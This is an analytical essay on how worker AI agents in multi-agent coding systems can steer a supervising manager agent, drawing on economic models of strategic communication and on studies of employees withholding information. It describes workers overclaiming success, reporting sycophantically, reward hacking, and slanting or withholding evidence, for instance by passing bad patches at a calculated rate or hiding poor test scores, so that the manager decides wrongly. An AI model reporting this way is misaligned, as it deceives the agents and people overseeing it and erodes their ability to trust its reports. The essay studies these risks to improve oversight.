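# How worker AI agents can steer the manager agent that supervises them

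## What an AI manager sees of its workers' work

Many AI systems now split one task among several agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as search files and run commands, then reads the results and chooses its next step. One agent, the manager, divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents, called workers, and acts on what they send back. Software companies often call the manager an orchestrator and the workers subagents. A worker finishes by sending the manager a written report. The transcript is the full record of an agent's actions, tool results and messages, and a worker's transcript is usually many times longer than its report. The harness is the software that runs the agents, gives them tools and controls which messages each agent receives.

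A manager agent directs its workers but gets most of its information about the work from them. A worker that makes a mistake, overstates its performance or pursues some other aim can therefore influence the manager. The worker's influence depends first on how much of the work the manager can see.

### One task, from brief to merged answer

Suppose a user asks a manager whether a new version of a company's software is ready for release. The manager creates five workers. One reads the test logs, another reads the open bug reports, and the other three check security, changes in outside code libraries, and the user documentation. Each worker reads 40,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word) and returns a 1,000-token report. The manager therefore receives 5,000 tokens, 2.5% as many as the 200,000 the workers read. It uses these reports to advise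 the user to release or to wait.

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one of two widely used coding agents that work this way by default. The manager writes the brief, and the worker starts with a fresh context window (the text that a model can take into account at once). The worker gets the brief, its own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not get the user's conversation with the manager or the files that the manager has already read. The worker's searches and commands stay in its own context, and "only its final message returns to the parent", according to Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*. A worker that Anthropic calls a fork does inherit the manager's whole conversation, but the manager still sees only the fork's final result.

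In Anthropic's interactive illustration *Explore the context window*, the manager sends a worker a 120-token brief about how a program handles session timeouts. The worker reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token report, about 7% of the length of what it read. The report comes with a short note of token counts and running time.

That note is one of a few facts that come from the harness rather than the worker. Claude Code also tells the manager if an error ends a worker's run or the worker reaches its turn limit. It adds a header to each report warning that any instructions or claims of approval inside carry no authority from the user, and it scans the text for passages that imitate the system's own messages. The scan doesn't change the text, and Anthropic states that it does not judge whether the content is malicious. The header and scan are aimed at reports that try to give orders,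 so they don't stop a false statement that the tests passed. In one permission mode, however, a separate classifier reviews both the worker's actions and its report before delivery.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows a similar pattern. Its workers return summaries instead of raw intermediate output, and Codex waits for all the results it has requested before merging them. OpenAI also sells this arrangement to developers as a service. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the service's harness delivers a worker's final response directly to its manager, labeled with the sender's name, and the manager chooses how much of its own history to pass down. OpenAI's built-in instructions for the manager describe all agents in the team as "equally intelligent and capable" and contain no advice about checking what a worker sends.

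A manager sees an even smaller share of the work when its workers create workers of their own. Claude Code allows this, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. If each of the five workers in the release example handed its reading to five more on the same terms, the lowest layer would read 1,000,000 tokens and the manager would still receive 5,000, or 0.5%. The user may see even less, since the manager can condense the reports in its answer.

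The 2.5% figure measures only volume, and a thousand well-chosen tokens may include everything in a log that bears on the release. The rest of the material is also saved. Claude Code keeps each worker's transcript in a separate file, for 30 days unless the user changes the setting, and the manager can resume a finished worker and question it. Developers who use OpenAI's hosted agents can retrieve every worker's saved history. In that system the manager and workers also share a set of files, so a manager that has asked for a change to a program can open the changed file or run the tests. If the job was to read and summarise, however, the report may be the only product the manager can inspect.

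Who picks the fraction matters more than its size. A manager that drew 5,000 tokens at random from the 200,000 would see just as little of the evidence, but no worker would have chosen which part it saw.

### Why designers accept so narrow a view

The manager's view is deliberately narrow. Even models with large context windows have limits, and OpenAI's *Subagents* names two problems that arise when notes, logs and command output flood the main conversation. In "context pollution", noise buries the useful information, and in "context rot", performance declines as less relevant detail piles up. The 200,000 tokens in the release example would fill the entire window in Anthropic's illustration before the manager started on the answer. Delegation keeps out the noise but also the evidence, because the harness cannot distinguish between them and leaves the sorting to the worker.

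Managers also delegate for speed. Workers running in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, while a single agent would need the sum of all their times. Delegating uses more tokens in total, because every worker does its own reading and reasoning, but it takes up less of the manager's context and shortens the wait.

Designers can also save money by having a cheaper model do the reading. The companies behind Claude Code and Codex both recommend this for light work, but by default a worker in either product runs on its manager's model unless someone, or in Claude Code the manager itself, selects another. For many users, though, Claude Code's built-in search worker runs on Opus when the manager runs on Fable, a stronger model. Wang and Mannby (2026) write in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* that both products create cheaper workers by default, which does not match the current settings.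 Their experiments on strong managers with weak workers apply to users who have chosen cheaper workers.

### Steering

The last line of the test log records that all tests passed, but thousands of lines earlier the log shows that the test program skipped forty tests of the payment system. The worker reports that all tests passed, so the manager advises release. If the manager had read the log itself, it would have advised the user to wait.

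This is steering: a report leads the manager to a different decision from the one it would make on the evidence itself, whether or not the worker intends it. Write E for the evidence, R for the report and d for the manager's way of deciding. Steering occurs when d(R) differs from d(E). The manager has to be the same in both cases, with the same model and instructions, or the comparison would pick up differences that have nothing to do with the report. Models also vary from one run to the next. Wang and Mannby got different outcomes in 13.0% of repeated pairs of trials, which is a good reason to compare rates. The size of the effect in the release example is then

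P(release | R) − P(release | E),

the amount by which the report changes the probability that the manager advises release.

Under this definition, a report whose every sentence is true can still steer the manager if the worker leaves out something that would have changed the manager's decision. Even a gross falsehood doesn't steer the manager if the decision would have been the same without it. Steering is a concern when it does harm, but it can also help. A worker with specialist instructions may report a fault that the manager would have missed, which leads the manager to the right decision instead of a wrong one.

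Wang and Mannby measure something close to these, which they call "harmful revision". An agent makes a harmful revision when it answers a question correctly with no other agent involved, but gives the attacker's wrong answer once a forged record reaches it. The baseline uses a store of documents without the forgery, so a harmful revision alone does not show that the worker was at fault. The manager might have believed the forged record if it had read it directly. Wang and Mannby therefore also let the manager search the store with the forgery in it. The difference between that condition and the delegated one corresponds to steering.

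In ordinary use nobody observes d(E), the decision the manager would have made if it had read all 200,000 tokens itself. The manager delegated the reading to avoid doing it, so someone would have to give the full text to a copy of the manager to find out. Most steering in deployed systems will therefore go unnoticed unless the decision later turns out badly and somebody goes back to the transcripts.

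A report can mislead for several reasons. The worker may make an honest mistake, such as reading the last line of the log and overlooking the earlier one. Language models also confabulate, producing plausible statements with no basis in what they have read. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of current agents.

The same list includes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that graders rate well, so if graders cannot see the work and favour reports of success, models learn to report success. One result is overclaiming, in which a worker reports work or success that its own transcript contradicts. Another is sycophantic reporting, in which the worker reports what its superior seems to want or already believe. A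 manager can invite this by asking a worker to confirm that the release is ready, which reveals the hoped-for answer. A worker that learned in training to agree can give that answer without planning to deceive anyone.

A worker may also be pursuing an aim other than the user's. An outsider can compromise it through the material it reads, and Anthropic warns that files, web pages and command output may carry instructions aimed at the manager. The worker may also be misaligned, with an aim from its training that conflicts with the user's. In either case, it writes its report to get the release approved or stopped.

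The manager may receive the same false report that all tests passed whether the cause is an honest error, a habit that training rewarded, or the worker's own aim, but the remedies differ. A second worker helps against honest error to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the first one's. That independence is unlikely when both run on the same model with similar briefs, since Anthropic has seen such agents repeatedly make the same choices. Errors that come from reward are biased toward optimism, so adding workers with the same training adds more optimism. A worker with its own aim can put the falsehood where it expects no check, so a procedure that catches most random mistakes may miss it every time.

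### Scalable oversight and the objection from error propagation

Research on scalable oversight studies how a supervisor can judge work it could not fully check alone, usually with AI help. For example, one model may criticise another's answer, two models may argue opposite sides before a judge, or assistants may break a large question into pieces small enough to verify. People need such methods because AI systems produce work that is too long or too difficult to review line by line. A manager with five workers has the same problem, however capable it is. It needs the workers to read the 200,000 tokens because it cannot check them all within its limits, so it has to act on information it cannot fully check. Economists would say that a worker then holds some real authority, meaning effective control over a decision because it has the relevant information, although the manager keeps the formal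 right to decide.

Partial checks are still useful because confirming a statement often takes much less work than finding it. The manager can look up a quoted line of the log using a few dozen tokens, but this confirms only that the line is there. To learn whether the log contains another line that matters, the manager has to read the log or trust an agent that has read it.

One could object that "steering" is just a grander name for ordinary error propagation, which engineers have long dealt with in systems with faulty components. A broken thermometer gives wrong readings to a heating controller, but we don't usually say that the thermometer steers the controller.

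Comparing a worker's report to a thermometer reading is fair when the mistake is honest and the manager has other sources of evidence. The comparison fails when the worker supplies the evidence for the check. An engineer who doubts a thermometer can read a different one, but a manager checking a worker's statement about tests by default has to rely on the worker's report and its answers to questions. A worker that overlooked skipped tests also writes the statement about them, so the manager sees neither the failure nor a sign of it. Training on a manager's approval could also teach a worker which of its statements get verified, which a thermometer cannot learn.

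Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, makes a similar argument about computer security. Code review, testing and incident investigation all assume that people are analysing an object that takes no part in the analysis. Once agents write code, summarise evidence and explain their own actions, the system being assessed supplies some of the analysis.

Human subordinates also write the reports their superiors judge them by, so the problem is older than AI. Dykstra replies that human delegation has developed institutions that software agents lack. A colleague who signs off on a change is responsible for it and can face questions and sanctions. Reviewers have had time to adapt to the pace of human work. Manipulating a colleague takes effort, while anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can influence how it interprets them. People also hedge and admit ignorance in ways that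 others learn to interpret, while AI systems write with nearly the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds for what they say. This last difference is one of degree and better training could shrink it, but the others depend more on the agent's surroundings than on the agent itself.

The objection does hold whenever the manager can get the evidence without going through the worker. If the harness runs the tests and sends the manager the result, or the manager opens the log, ordinary quality control can deal with a worker's mistake as it would any other component fault. In Wang and Mannby's experiments, contact with the original evidence at the moment of decision best predicted whether an agent would settle on the wrong answer.

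## Formal models of an informed subordinate and a superior who decides

A manager that delegates its reading sees a worker's report instead of the evidence. Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled this kind of situation with a sender, who has information, and a receiver, who has to decide. Here the worker is the sender and the manager is the receiver. Most of the models assume that the manager knows what the worker wants, expects the worker to slant its report accordingly, and updates its beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require (economists call this being Bayesian). Even such a manager usually makes worse decisions than it would if it saw the evidence itself, so a worker can steer a manager that isn't gullible.

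### Reports that the manager cannot verify

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the standard model of what economists call cheap talk, a report that takes no effort to write and that the manager cannot check. The worker observes a number and sends a message, and the manager then chooses an action that determines how well both of them do. The worker and manager want somewhat different actions, and both know how large the difference is.

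Suppose the company in the release example will give its new version to only some of its users in the first week, and a worker has read the evidence on what share that should be. The right share, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager chooses an action a, and its loss is (a − θ)², which is smallest when a equals θ. The worker has a bias b of 0.05 toward release, so its loss is (a − θ − 0.05)², which is smallest when a equals θ + 0.05.

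This worker cannot report θ exactly and be believed. If the manager believed the reports, a worker that found 0.40 would report 0.45. A manager that expected this would subtract 0.05, which would give the worker a reason to add 0.10, and so on without end. Crawford and Sobel showed that the two can reach an equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, only if the reports become vague. In effect, the worker reports only which of several intervals contains θ.

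The bias b determines the intervals. With b = 0.05 there are at most three, with cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. The manager answers each report with the middle of its interval, so its possible actions are 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. A worker that finds θ = 0.133 prefers an action of 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.3, so it gains nothing by switching to the neighbouring report. For the worker to be indifferent at every cut, each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2. Four intervals would need a total length of at least 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, but the full range of θ has length 1.

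Within an interval of length L, the manager's average squared error is L²/12. Weighting the error in each of the three intervals by the probability that θ falls there gives an expected loss of 0.0159. Without any report, the manager would choose 0.5 and have an expected loss of 0.0833. If the manager let the worker decide, the action would always be 0.05 too high and the loss would be 0.05², or 0.0025.

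Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared these last two arrangements, asking for reports and handing over the decision. Handing over the decision is better for the superior unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the superior's uncertainty. The same calculation for other biases shows how far this goes:

| Worker's bias | Distinct reports possible | Loss if the manager decides from the report | Loss if the worker decides |
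|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

In this example, the manager does better by handing over the decision whenever the bias is below about 0.29. Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the subordinate's choice typically makes the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This casts doubt on AI products in which somebody approves or refuses an agent's proposals, though the result concerns a superior who knows the size of the bias. A company that isn't sure whether its worker has a bias of 0.05 or a different goal altogether has good reason to keep the veto.

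The manager allows for the worker's bias toward release, so the bias doesn't inflate the manager's decisions on average. But it gives the manager less detail, especially when the news is good. The report "very few users" covers a range of 0.133, while "many users" covers everything from 0.467 up. Bad news from a worker known to lean toward optimism is therefore more informative than good news. The worker is worse off too, with an expected loss of 0.0184 instead of the 0.0025 it would have if it could bind itself to report θ exactly.

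Three intervals is the most informative outcome possible at this bias. There is always another equilibrium in which the manager ignores the reports, so what the worker writes makes no difference. The underlying theorem holds, but its original proof contained incorrect statements, which *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies and corrects.

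Two of the assumptions fit AI workers well. A false sentence takes no more tokens than a true one, and a manager that has only a worker's summary often cannot check it. The assumption that the manager knows the worker's bias is much less realistic. That bias depends on the worker's training, its instructions and anything it has read during the task, and the manager may not even know the direction of the bias.

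The model also assumes that the worker adjusts its reports to the manager's scepticism, which a trained model may not do. Suppose training has left a worker reporting 0.05 too high whatever the manager does with the number. A manager that knew this could subtract 0.05 and recover θ exactly, with no loss. Scepticism adds to the manager's loss when the worker changes its reports in response. Even a manager that believed every report would lose only 0.0025 (leaving aside values near the top of the scale), since this amounts to letting the worker decide. With a bias of 0.30, however, the trusting manager does worse than one that never reads the reports.

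### A reporting rule fixed in advance

Training settles much of how a worker reports before the worker sees any particular task. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analysed a sender whose reporting rule is also fixed in advance. The sender chooses the rule, the receiver learns it, and the sender cannot then distort or hide the result. In their example, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its full outcome to a judge.

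The same numbers work for a worker that reviews patches, which are proposed changes to a program. A patch is good with probability 0.3. The manager accepts a patch if it is at least 50% likely to be good, and the worker wants every patch accepted. With no report the manager rejects them all. With fully honest reports it accepts 30%. The worker does best with a rule that always passes good patches and also passes bad ones with probability 3/7. Then

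P(good | passed) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough. The manager accepts 60% of the patches although it knows that 70% are bad, that the worker wants acceptance and exactly how the worker reports.

This works because probability theory restricts only the average of the manager's beliefs. Before the report, the manager thinks a patch is 30% likely to be good, so its beliefs after the report must average 30%. The worker's rule splits them into 50% for the patches it passes and 0% for those it fails, and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The worker loses nothing by failing a patch, since the manager would have rejected it anyway. A pass raises the manager's belief to exactly the 50% it needs to accept, and raising it further would mean passing fewer patches. No rule can get more than 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of patches past a manager that reasons correctly.

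The manager gains nothing from this arrangement. It accepts all the good patches (30% of the total) and rejects bad patches that make up another 40%, so it is right 70% of the time, the same as if it had rejected every patch without reading it.

| How the worker reports | Patches accepted | Manager is right |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 30% | 100% |
| Passes good patches and 3/7 of bad ones, manager knows the rule | 60% | 70% |
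| Passes everything, manager knows it | 0% | 70% |
| Passes everything, manager believes it | 100% | 30% |

The release example measured steering by the change in the probability of acceptance. By that measure, the worker's best rule steers the manager by 30 percentage points, while honest reporting does not steer the manager. A manager who believes the worker's reports can be steered by 70 points.

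A stricter manager can get better reports if the worker adapts its rule to the manager's standard. If the manager accepts only patches that are at least 90% likely to be good, the worker's best rule passes bad patches 1 time in 21. The manager then accepts a third of the patches and is right 96.7% of the time. If the worker instead kept passing 3/7 of bad patches, the same manager would reject everything and again be right 70% of the time.

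The opposite happens when workers are usually right. If 80% of patches are good, a manager with a threshold of 50% accepts every patch by default, including the one in five that is bad, and the worker has no reason to tell it anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, a sender gains by informing a receiver only if the receiver would not already do what the sender wants. A more reliable worker may therefore face less pressure to reveal its remaining mistakes, unless the manager raises its threshold as the worker improves.

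Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender, a trained model has a general habit in place before any particular patch arrives, because its weights stay the same from task to task. They compare this commitment to that of a school that commits itself to coarse grades although it knows every student's marks. But a language model's habit depends on context, and a brief that stresses a deadline could produce a different pass rate from one that stresses security. The manager also needs the worker's rule for passing patches. A manager that starts a new session doesn't have the worker's record, so somebody would have to measure the worker's pass rates on patches of known quality and supply them.

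A rule like this can emerge without anyone choosing it. If developers reward a worker for acceptance, training favours whatever rule their graders accept most often. Graders that track how passed patches turn out would push the worker toward the 3/7 rule, because they would lose confidence in it if it passed more bad patches. If graders trust every pass, training would instead push the worker toward passing everything.

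Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that a sender without commitment cannot gain more than a sender with it. The 60% is therefore an upper limit for every kind of worker, provided that the manager has the right starting belief and updates it correctly. If the limit fails in practice, it is probably because the manager does not meet one of these conditions. The limit does not apply to a manager that treats a clean report as proof, or to one that starts out believing that 60% of patches are good.

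### Reports that the manager can verify

A manager is in a much stronger position if the worker can withhold facts but cannot invent them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them, perhaps because the customer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) studies the same kind of disclosure. A harness for AI agents could create this situation by attaching the actual test output to any result that a worker cites.

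The customer's best response is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds something only if it is very bad. The salesman can then do no better than disclose everything. To see why, suppose a worker has run a test program that gives a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and can either show the certified score or say nothing. If the manager assumed that a silent worker had the average score of 50, every worker that scored above 50 would show its score. Only workers below 50 would stay silent, and they average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. The average among silent workers would then fall to 12.5, and keep falling until only a worker with a score of 0 had no reason to disclose.

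This argument holds even if the worker is entirely selfish and nobody checks its honesty. The only pressure on the worker to disclose comes from how the manager interprets silence. Milgrom states two conditions, that communication is costless and that the decision-maker can detect any withholding. Both are in doubt when a worker condenses 40,000 tokens into 1,000.

Take detection first. The manager in the release example can't tell that the worker left out the forty skipped tests. A small change to the scores shows how much this matters. Suppose the worker has a certified score only half the time and otherwise has nothing to show, and the manager can't tell which. A worker with a poor score can now pass for one with no score. It will hide any score below the value t (on a scale from 0 to 1) that the manager infers from silence, so that

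t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5t).

The numerator adds the expected quality of workers without a score to that of workers hiding one, and the denominator is the probability of silence. The solution is t = 0.414, so a worker that has a score hides it 41% of the time. Even if workers have scores 90% of the time, the manager's modest doubt about whether a score exists lets them hide the lowest 24%.

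Short reports also make deliberate omissions harder to detect. A worker that returns 2.5% of what it read has to leave out nearly everything, and most of the omissions are innocent. If the manager treated every omission as a sign of trouble, it would have to reject all reports. It can be suspicious only when a report omits specific items it requested in advance, such as the number of skipped tests. If the worker leaves that number out, the manager can reasonably assume the worst.

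To assume the worst about missing evidence, the manager also has to know what the worker wants. Milgrom's customer knows that the salesman wants to sell more. If someone has compromised the worker, the manager may not know whether the worker is trying to get the release approved or to stop it, so a missing test result could be withheld good news or withheld bad news. Disclosure also doesn't help with evidence that the worker never collected, and a worker that expects a bad result can choose not to run the test.

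Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, divided most earlier theory into models where the informed party can withhold facts but not lie and models where it can lie without penalty. Kartik studied the intermediate case, where lying is possible but carries some penalty for the liar. Training a model to be honest may have a similar effect if it leaves the model able to state falsehoods but less likely to state large ones. A worker that faces a greater penalty for bigger lies will exaggerate only so far, and a manager that knows how far can correct for most of it. The correction fails near the top of the scale, where the worker has no room left to exaggerate and excellent results look the same as merely good ones.

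### Formal and real authority

So far, only the worker has had the information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) lets both the manager and the worker look for it. They face several possible projects, some of them disastrous, so neither would pick one blindly. By putting in effort, the manager learns the value of every project with probability E, and the worker with probability e. The manager has the formal right to choose, and when it is informed, it picks its own favourite. When only the worker is informed, the worker recommends the project it likes best, and the manager approves because the recommendation is on average better for the manager than doing nothing.

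The worker therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If the manager finds the answer by itself 10% of the time (E = 0.1) and the worker finds it 90% of the time (e = 0.9), the worker in effect decides 81% of cases, the manager decides 10%, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough to act. Because the manager signs off on everything, it would appear from approval records to be in charge of every case.

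In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager that looks into more of the work takes back real authority but weakens the worker's incentive to investigate. The worker's effort matters only when the manager has failed to find the answer. If the manager finds it with probability E, and the worker gains v from seeing its own favourite chosen, the return on a little more effort is proportional to (1 − E)v. Raising E from 10% to 50% cuts (1 − E)v from 0.9v to 0.5v, so the worker investigates less. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why a superior might deliberately stay overloaded, with too many subordinates to follow closely, because they take more initiative when the superior knows less.

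The model's calculation of real authority applies to AI workers better than its theory of effort does. A manager with five workers and a limited context window has a low E even if nobody planned it, and adding workers lowers the share of each one's work that it can examine. The theory of effort predicts that a worker will search a log less thoroughly if the manager might search it too. There is less reason to expect this of a language model, which starts from a written brief and usually cannot tell how much the manager will check. If that is right, designers can add checks without losing much initiative, which would give AI managers an advantage over human ones. However, training could teach a worker to put in effort only where its graders looked.

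### Rewards for agreeing with the superior

None of these models explains why a worker without any stake in the release would slant its report. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced the slant to how superiors evaluate work. A firm has to reward good work to motivate its workers. When nobody can measure the work objectively, the firm relies on the supervisor's opinion, which gives workers a reason to conform to it.

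*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a simple version of the model. A boss wants to know a number X and has a rough estimate, B. An employee can work to get a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true X, the boss can judge the employee only by how close the reported number is to B. This works as long as the employee doesn't know B, because the best way to get close to B is then to estimate X well. Once the employee can find out something about B, they can also get closer to it by studying the boss instead of the problem.

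A numerical example shows how strong the pull is. Suppose the employee's own estimate has an error variance of 1, the boss's estimate has an error variance of 4, and the employee picks up a hint of the boss's opinion that adds a further error variance of 5. All the errors are independent and normally distributed, and nobody has any other information about X. An employee who wanted the best estimate of X would give the hint a weight of 10%, because it is a noisy signal of an already noisy opinion, while one who wanted to land close to B would give it 50%.

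The boss can only partly undo this by subtracting its own opinion from the report. The employee's error in guessing that opinion remains, which leaves an estimate of X with an error variance of 6. The employee's original estimate was four times as precise as the boss's, but the one the boss recovers is less precise than the boss's own. If the employee knew B exactly, it would report B, and the boss would mistake its own view for independent confirmation.

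This theory shows how a reward that depends on agreement can produce sycophantic reporting, even when the subordinate has no wish to please and no dishonest intent. Developers of language models often cannot measure whether an answer is right, so they rely on people or other models to rate it. A rater with an opinion about the answer is in the boss's position. When the model later works as an agent, its manager does not reward it for agreeing, but it may still tend to agree because of its training.

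A manager agent can avoid hinting at its opinion more easily than a human boss can. A worker with a fresh context learns the manager's opinion only from its brief, so a neutrally worded brief gives it little to echo. But a fork in Claude Code inherits every opinion the manager has expressed in the conversation. Context that helps a worker understand its task can also make its agreement with the manager less informative.

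The Overcoming Bias post objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide its opinion until the employee has reported, yet bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests that most bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them, so a middle boss wants agreement more than information. The same could happen in an agent system with several layers if a middle manager had learned that consistent reports from below make its own report more acceptable to its superior. The default arrangement of such systems does not require this.

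Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep their workers honest, and that the urge to conform leads to more centralised decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disagreed, showing in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract can get both full effort and truthful reports. Both results may well be right about their own cases, since rewarding closeness to the superior's estimate produces conformity, but a designer with enough freedom can reward something else. For AI, the people who write the reward would have to know enough about what the worker and the rater each observe to design it well.

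A worker that dislikes disagreement may conform even when its facts are verifiable and no pay is at stake. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) models an informed sender who can disclose evidence and who minds if the receiver seems to disagree. The sender discloses only part of what it knows, and the disclosure tends to confirm the initial view of whichever party is more confident. The receiver learns more from senders whose initial views differ from its own, if both parties are about equally confident. Applied to agents, this would count against using a copy of the manager as its worker and against briefs that sound very sure of the answer. This prediction holds only for workers that behave as if disagreement were unpleasant.

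### Loss through several layers

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models how a firm loses control as it adds levels of management. Each level carries out only part of what the level above intends. If every level preserves a fraction α of that intent, αⁿ survives n levels. With α = 0.9, four levels leave 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. Williamson used this to explain why firms do not grow without limit, because a bigger firm needs more levels, and at some point the loss of control outweighs the gain from size.

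The same arithmetic applies to information passed upward. Claude Code allows three layers of workers by default. With all three in use, a fact found in the lowest layer passes through three reports to reach the manager, then through the manager's answer to reach the user. If each of these four handovers keeps nine in ten relevant facts, the user gets about two thirds of them.

Designers can reduce the number of handovers by giving each manager more workers. 625 readers need four layers with five workers to a manager but only two with twenty-five, in which case the share of information that gets through is 0.9², or 0.81. But each manager then has five times as many reports to read and less capacity to check each one, so each worker gains real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. The manager may also drop more of what it reads, which would lower α below 0.9.

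Williamson's formula treats the losses as if each level discarded a random tenth of what it received. A summary should lose less of what matters. If each layer drops only trivia, it may preserve 99% of what matters, and four layers would still keep 96%. Layers that run on the same model might also drop the same things. Most of the loss would then happen at the first handover, and the total retained would be closer to 90% than to 66%. However, the same kind of fact would be lost every time. If the shared habit is to drop awkward qualifications, those qualifications will not reach the top.

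Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes a more worrying process, in which each layer loses detail and also aims at the wrong target. An agent whose success depends on approval checks its work against what it expects its superior to approve, which only approximates the task. In a chain of agents, every layer does this with the layer above. Lumbroso argues that the errors compound unnoticed because each layer has to trust the previous one's endorsement. The human at the top would then be approving work that fits a series of guesses, each based on the last, about what the human wants.

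Lumbroso puts no numbers on this, but Williamson's arithmetic can illustrate it. Suppose that each layer's target has a correlation of 0.9 with what the layer above really wants, and that the errors are independent. After four layers, the correlation between the lowest worker's target and the user's wishes is again 0.66. Greater capability makes a worker that drops facts at random less harmful, because it drops fewer of them, but it makes a worker with the wrong target better at reaching that target.

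This argument relies on a distinction between reports meant to win approval and reports meant to inform. Lumbroso calls the first use of language "cybernetic", from the Greek for helmsman, because its purpose is to bring about an action. The second is "epistemic" and succeeds if the words are accurate and the reader can verify them. Both are legitimate, and most communication mixes them. The problem is text that looks like an explanation but whose content depends on what will win approval.

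A manager often cannot tell from the wording alone which kind of report it has received. In Lumbroso's example, an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. This could be a true account or a gloss to prevent further questions. An informative account can be tied to something outside itself, such as the changed file and a reason that would have supported a different choice in other circumstances. If the agent says it kept the newer version because the older one referred to a deleted part of the program, the manager can look for that reference. This check can expose a false reason, but it is possible only if the report gives a reason.

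Readers seem to respond to the form of an explanation. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Lumbroso also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice.

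How far a worker can win approval without informing the manager depends on the manager. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the worker cares only about acceptance, but it still tells the manager the truth about four of every seven bad patches, because the manager would otherwise reject everything. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given whatever the content. A manager that accepts 80% reliable work by default fits this definition, and its workers can win approval without informing it at all. If the manager's answer depends on the content, and someone checks that content against the facts, a worker has to supply some information to win approval.

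Lumbroso's paper is a position paper. Its three main cases come from Lumbroso's own projects, have no comparison group, and don't measure whether errors compound through layers of agents. Lumbroso proposes a record format that states what would have changed each decision, but the format hasn't yet been tested as a way of improving oversight. The reasoning behind the format does provide an exception to Williamson's multiplication. A fact that reaches the top only through successive summaries has to survive each one, but when a reason comes with a pointer to the evidence, an agent at any level can check it if it has access to the original. If the lowest worker's report includes the location of the log line about the skipped tests, and every layer passes that location on, the manager can read the line in the log even if the layers in between have paraphrased it badly.

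## Studies of people reporting to their superiors

Economic models predict that a subordinate with its own aims will slant what it tells a superior. Since at least the 1960s, psychologists and organisation researchers have studied upward distortion among real employees, meaning the loss, softening or slanting of information as subordinates pass it to superiors. They have found plenty of it, often for reasons the models leave out, such as embarrassment or the belief that speaking up is pointless. They know much less about how much information is lost, or how often a superior makes a worse decision as a result.

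### What employees keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries, and asked about times they had kept a concern from a superior. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up in their current organisation, and nearly a quarter said they were not comfortable at all.

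The interviewees most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% of them mentioned. Almost as many (35%) had kept back problems with how the organisation worked, or ideas for improving it. An employee of a non-profit told Milliken and colleagues that staff usually didn't tell the people in charge of a project about gaps in the research. This is close to the release example, where the manager never learns about the forty skipped tests.

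The 85% includes everyone who had ever kept quiet, even someone who had raised 99 concerns and withheld one, so it doesn't show how often people keep quiet. The interviewees were volunteers from part-time MBA classes at one university, most of them fairly young, and they described events from memory. Milliken and colleagues thought that any bias from wanting to look good would make the figure too low, because MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up.

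Tourish and Robson (*Critical upward feedback in organisations*, 2003) found that senior managers got little informal feedback from their staff, and that what they did get was inaccurately positive. The managers thought they got more feedback than they did. They were unaware of the distortion and unwilling to consider that it might exist. They also discouraged criticism, which probably helped cause the distortion.

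Earlier researchers tried to identify which employees most distort what they tell superiors. In the early 1970s, Athanassiades treated distortion as a way for subordinates to pursue their own goals. Read (1962) and Roberts and O'Reilly (1974) both studied ambition and trust. From these two studies, Milliken and colleagues conclude that employees seem to filter most when they hope for promotion and when they distrust their supervisor, but add that the evidence is inconsistent.

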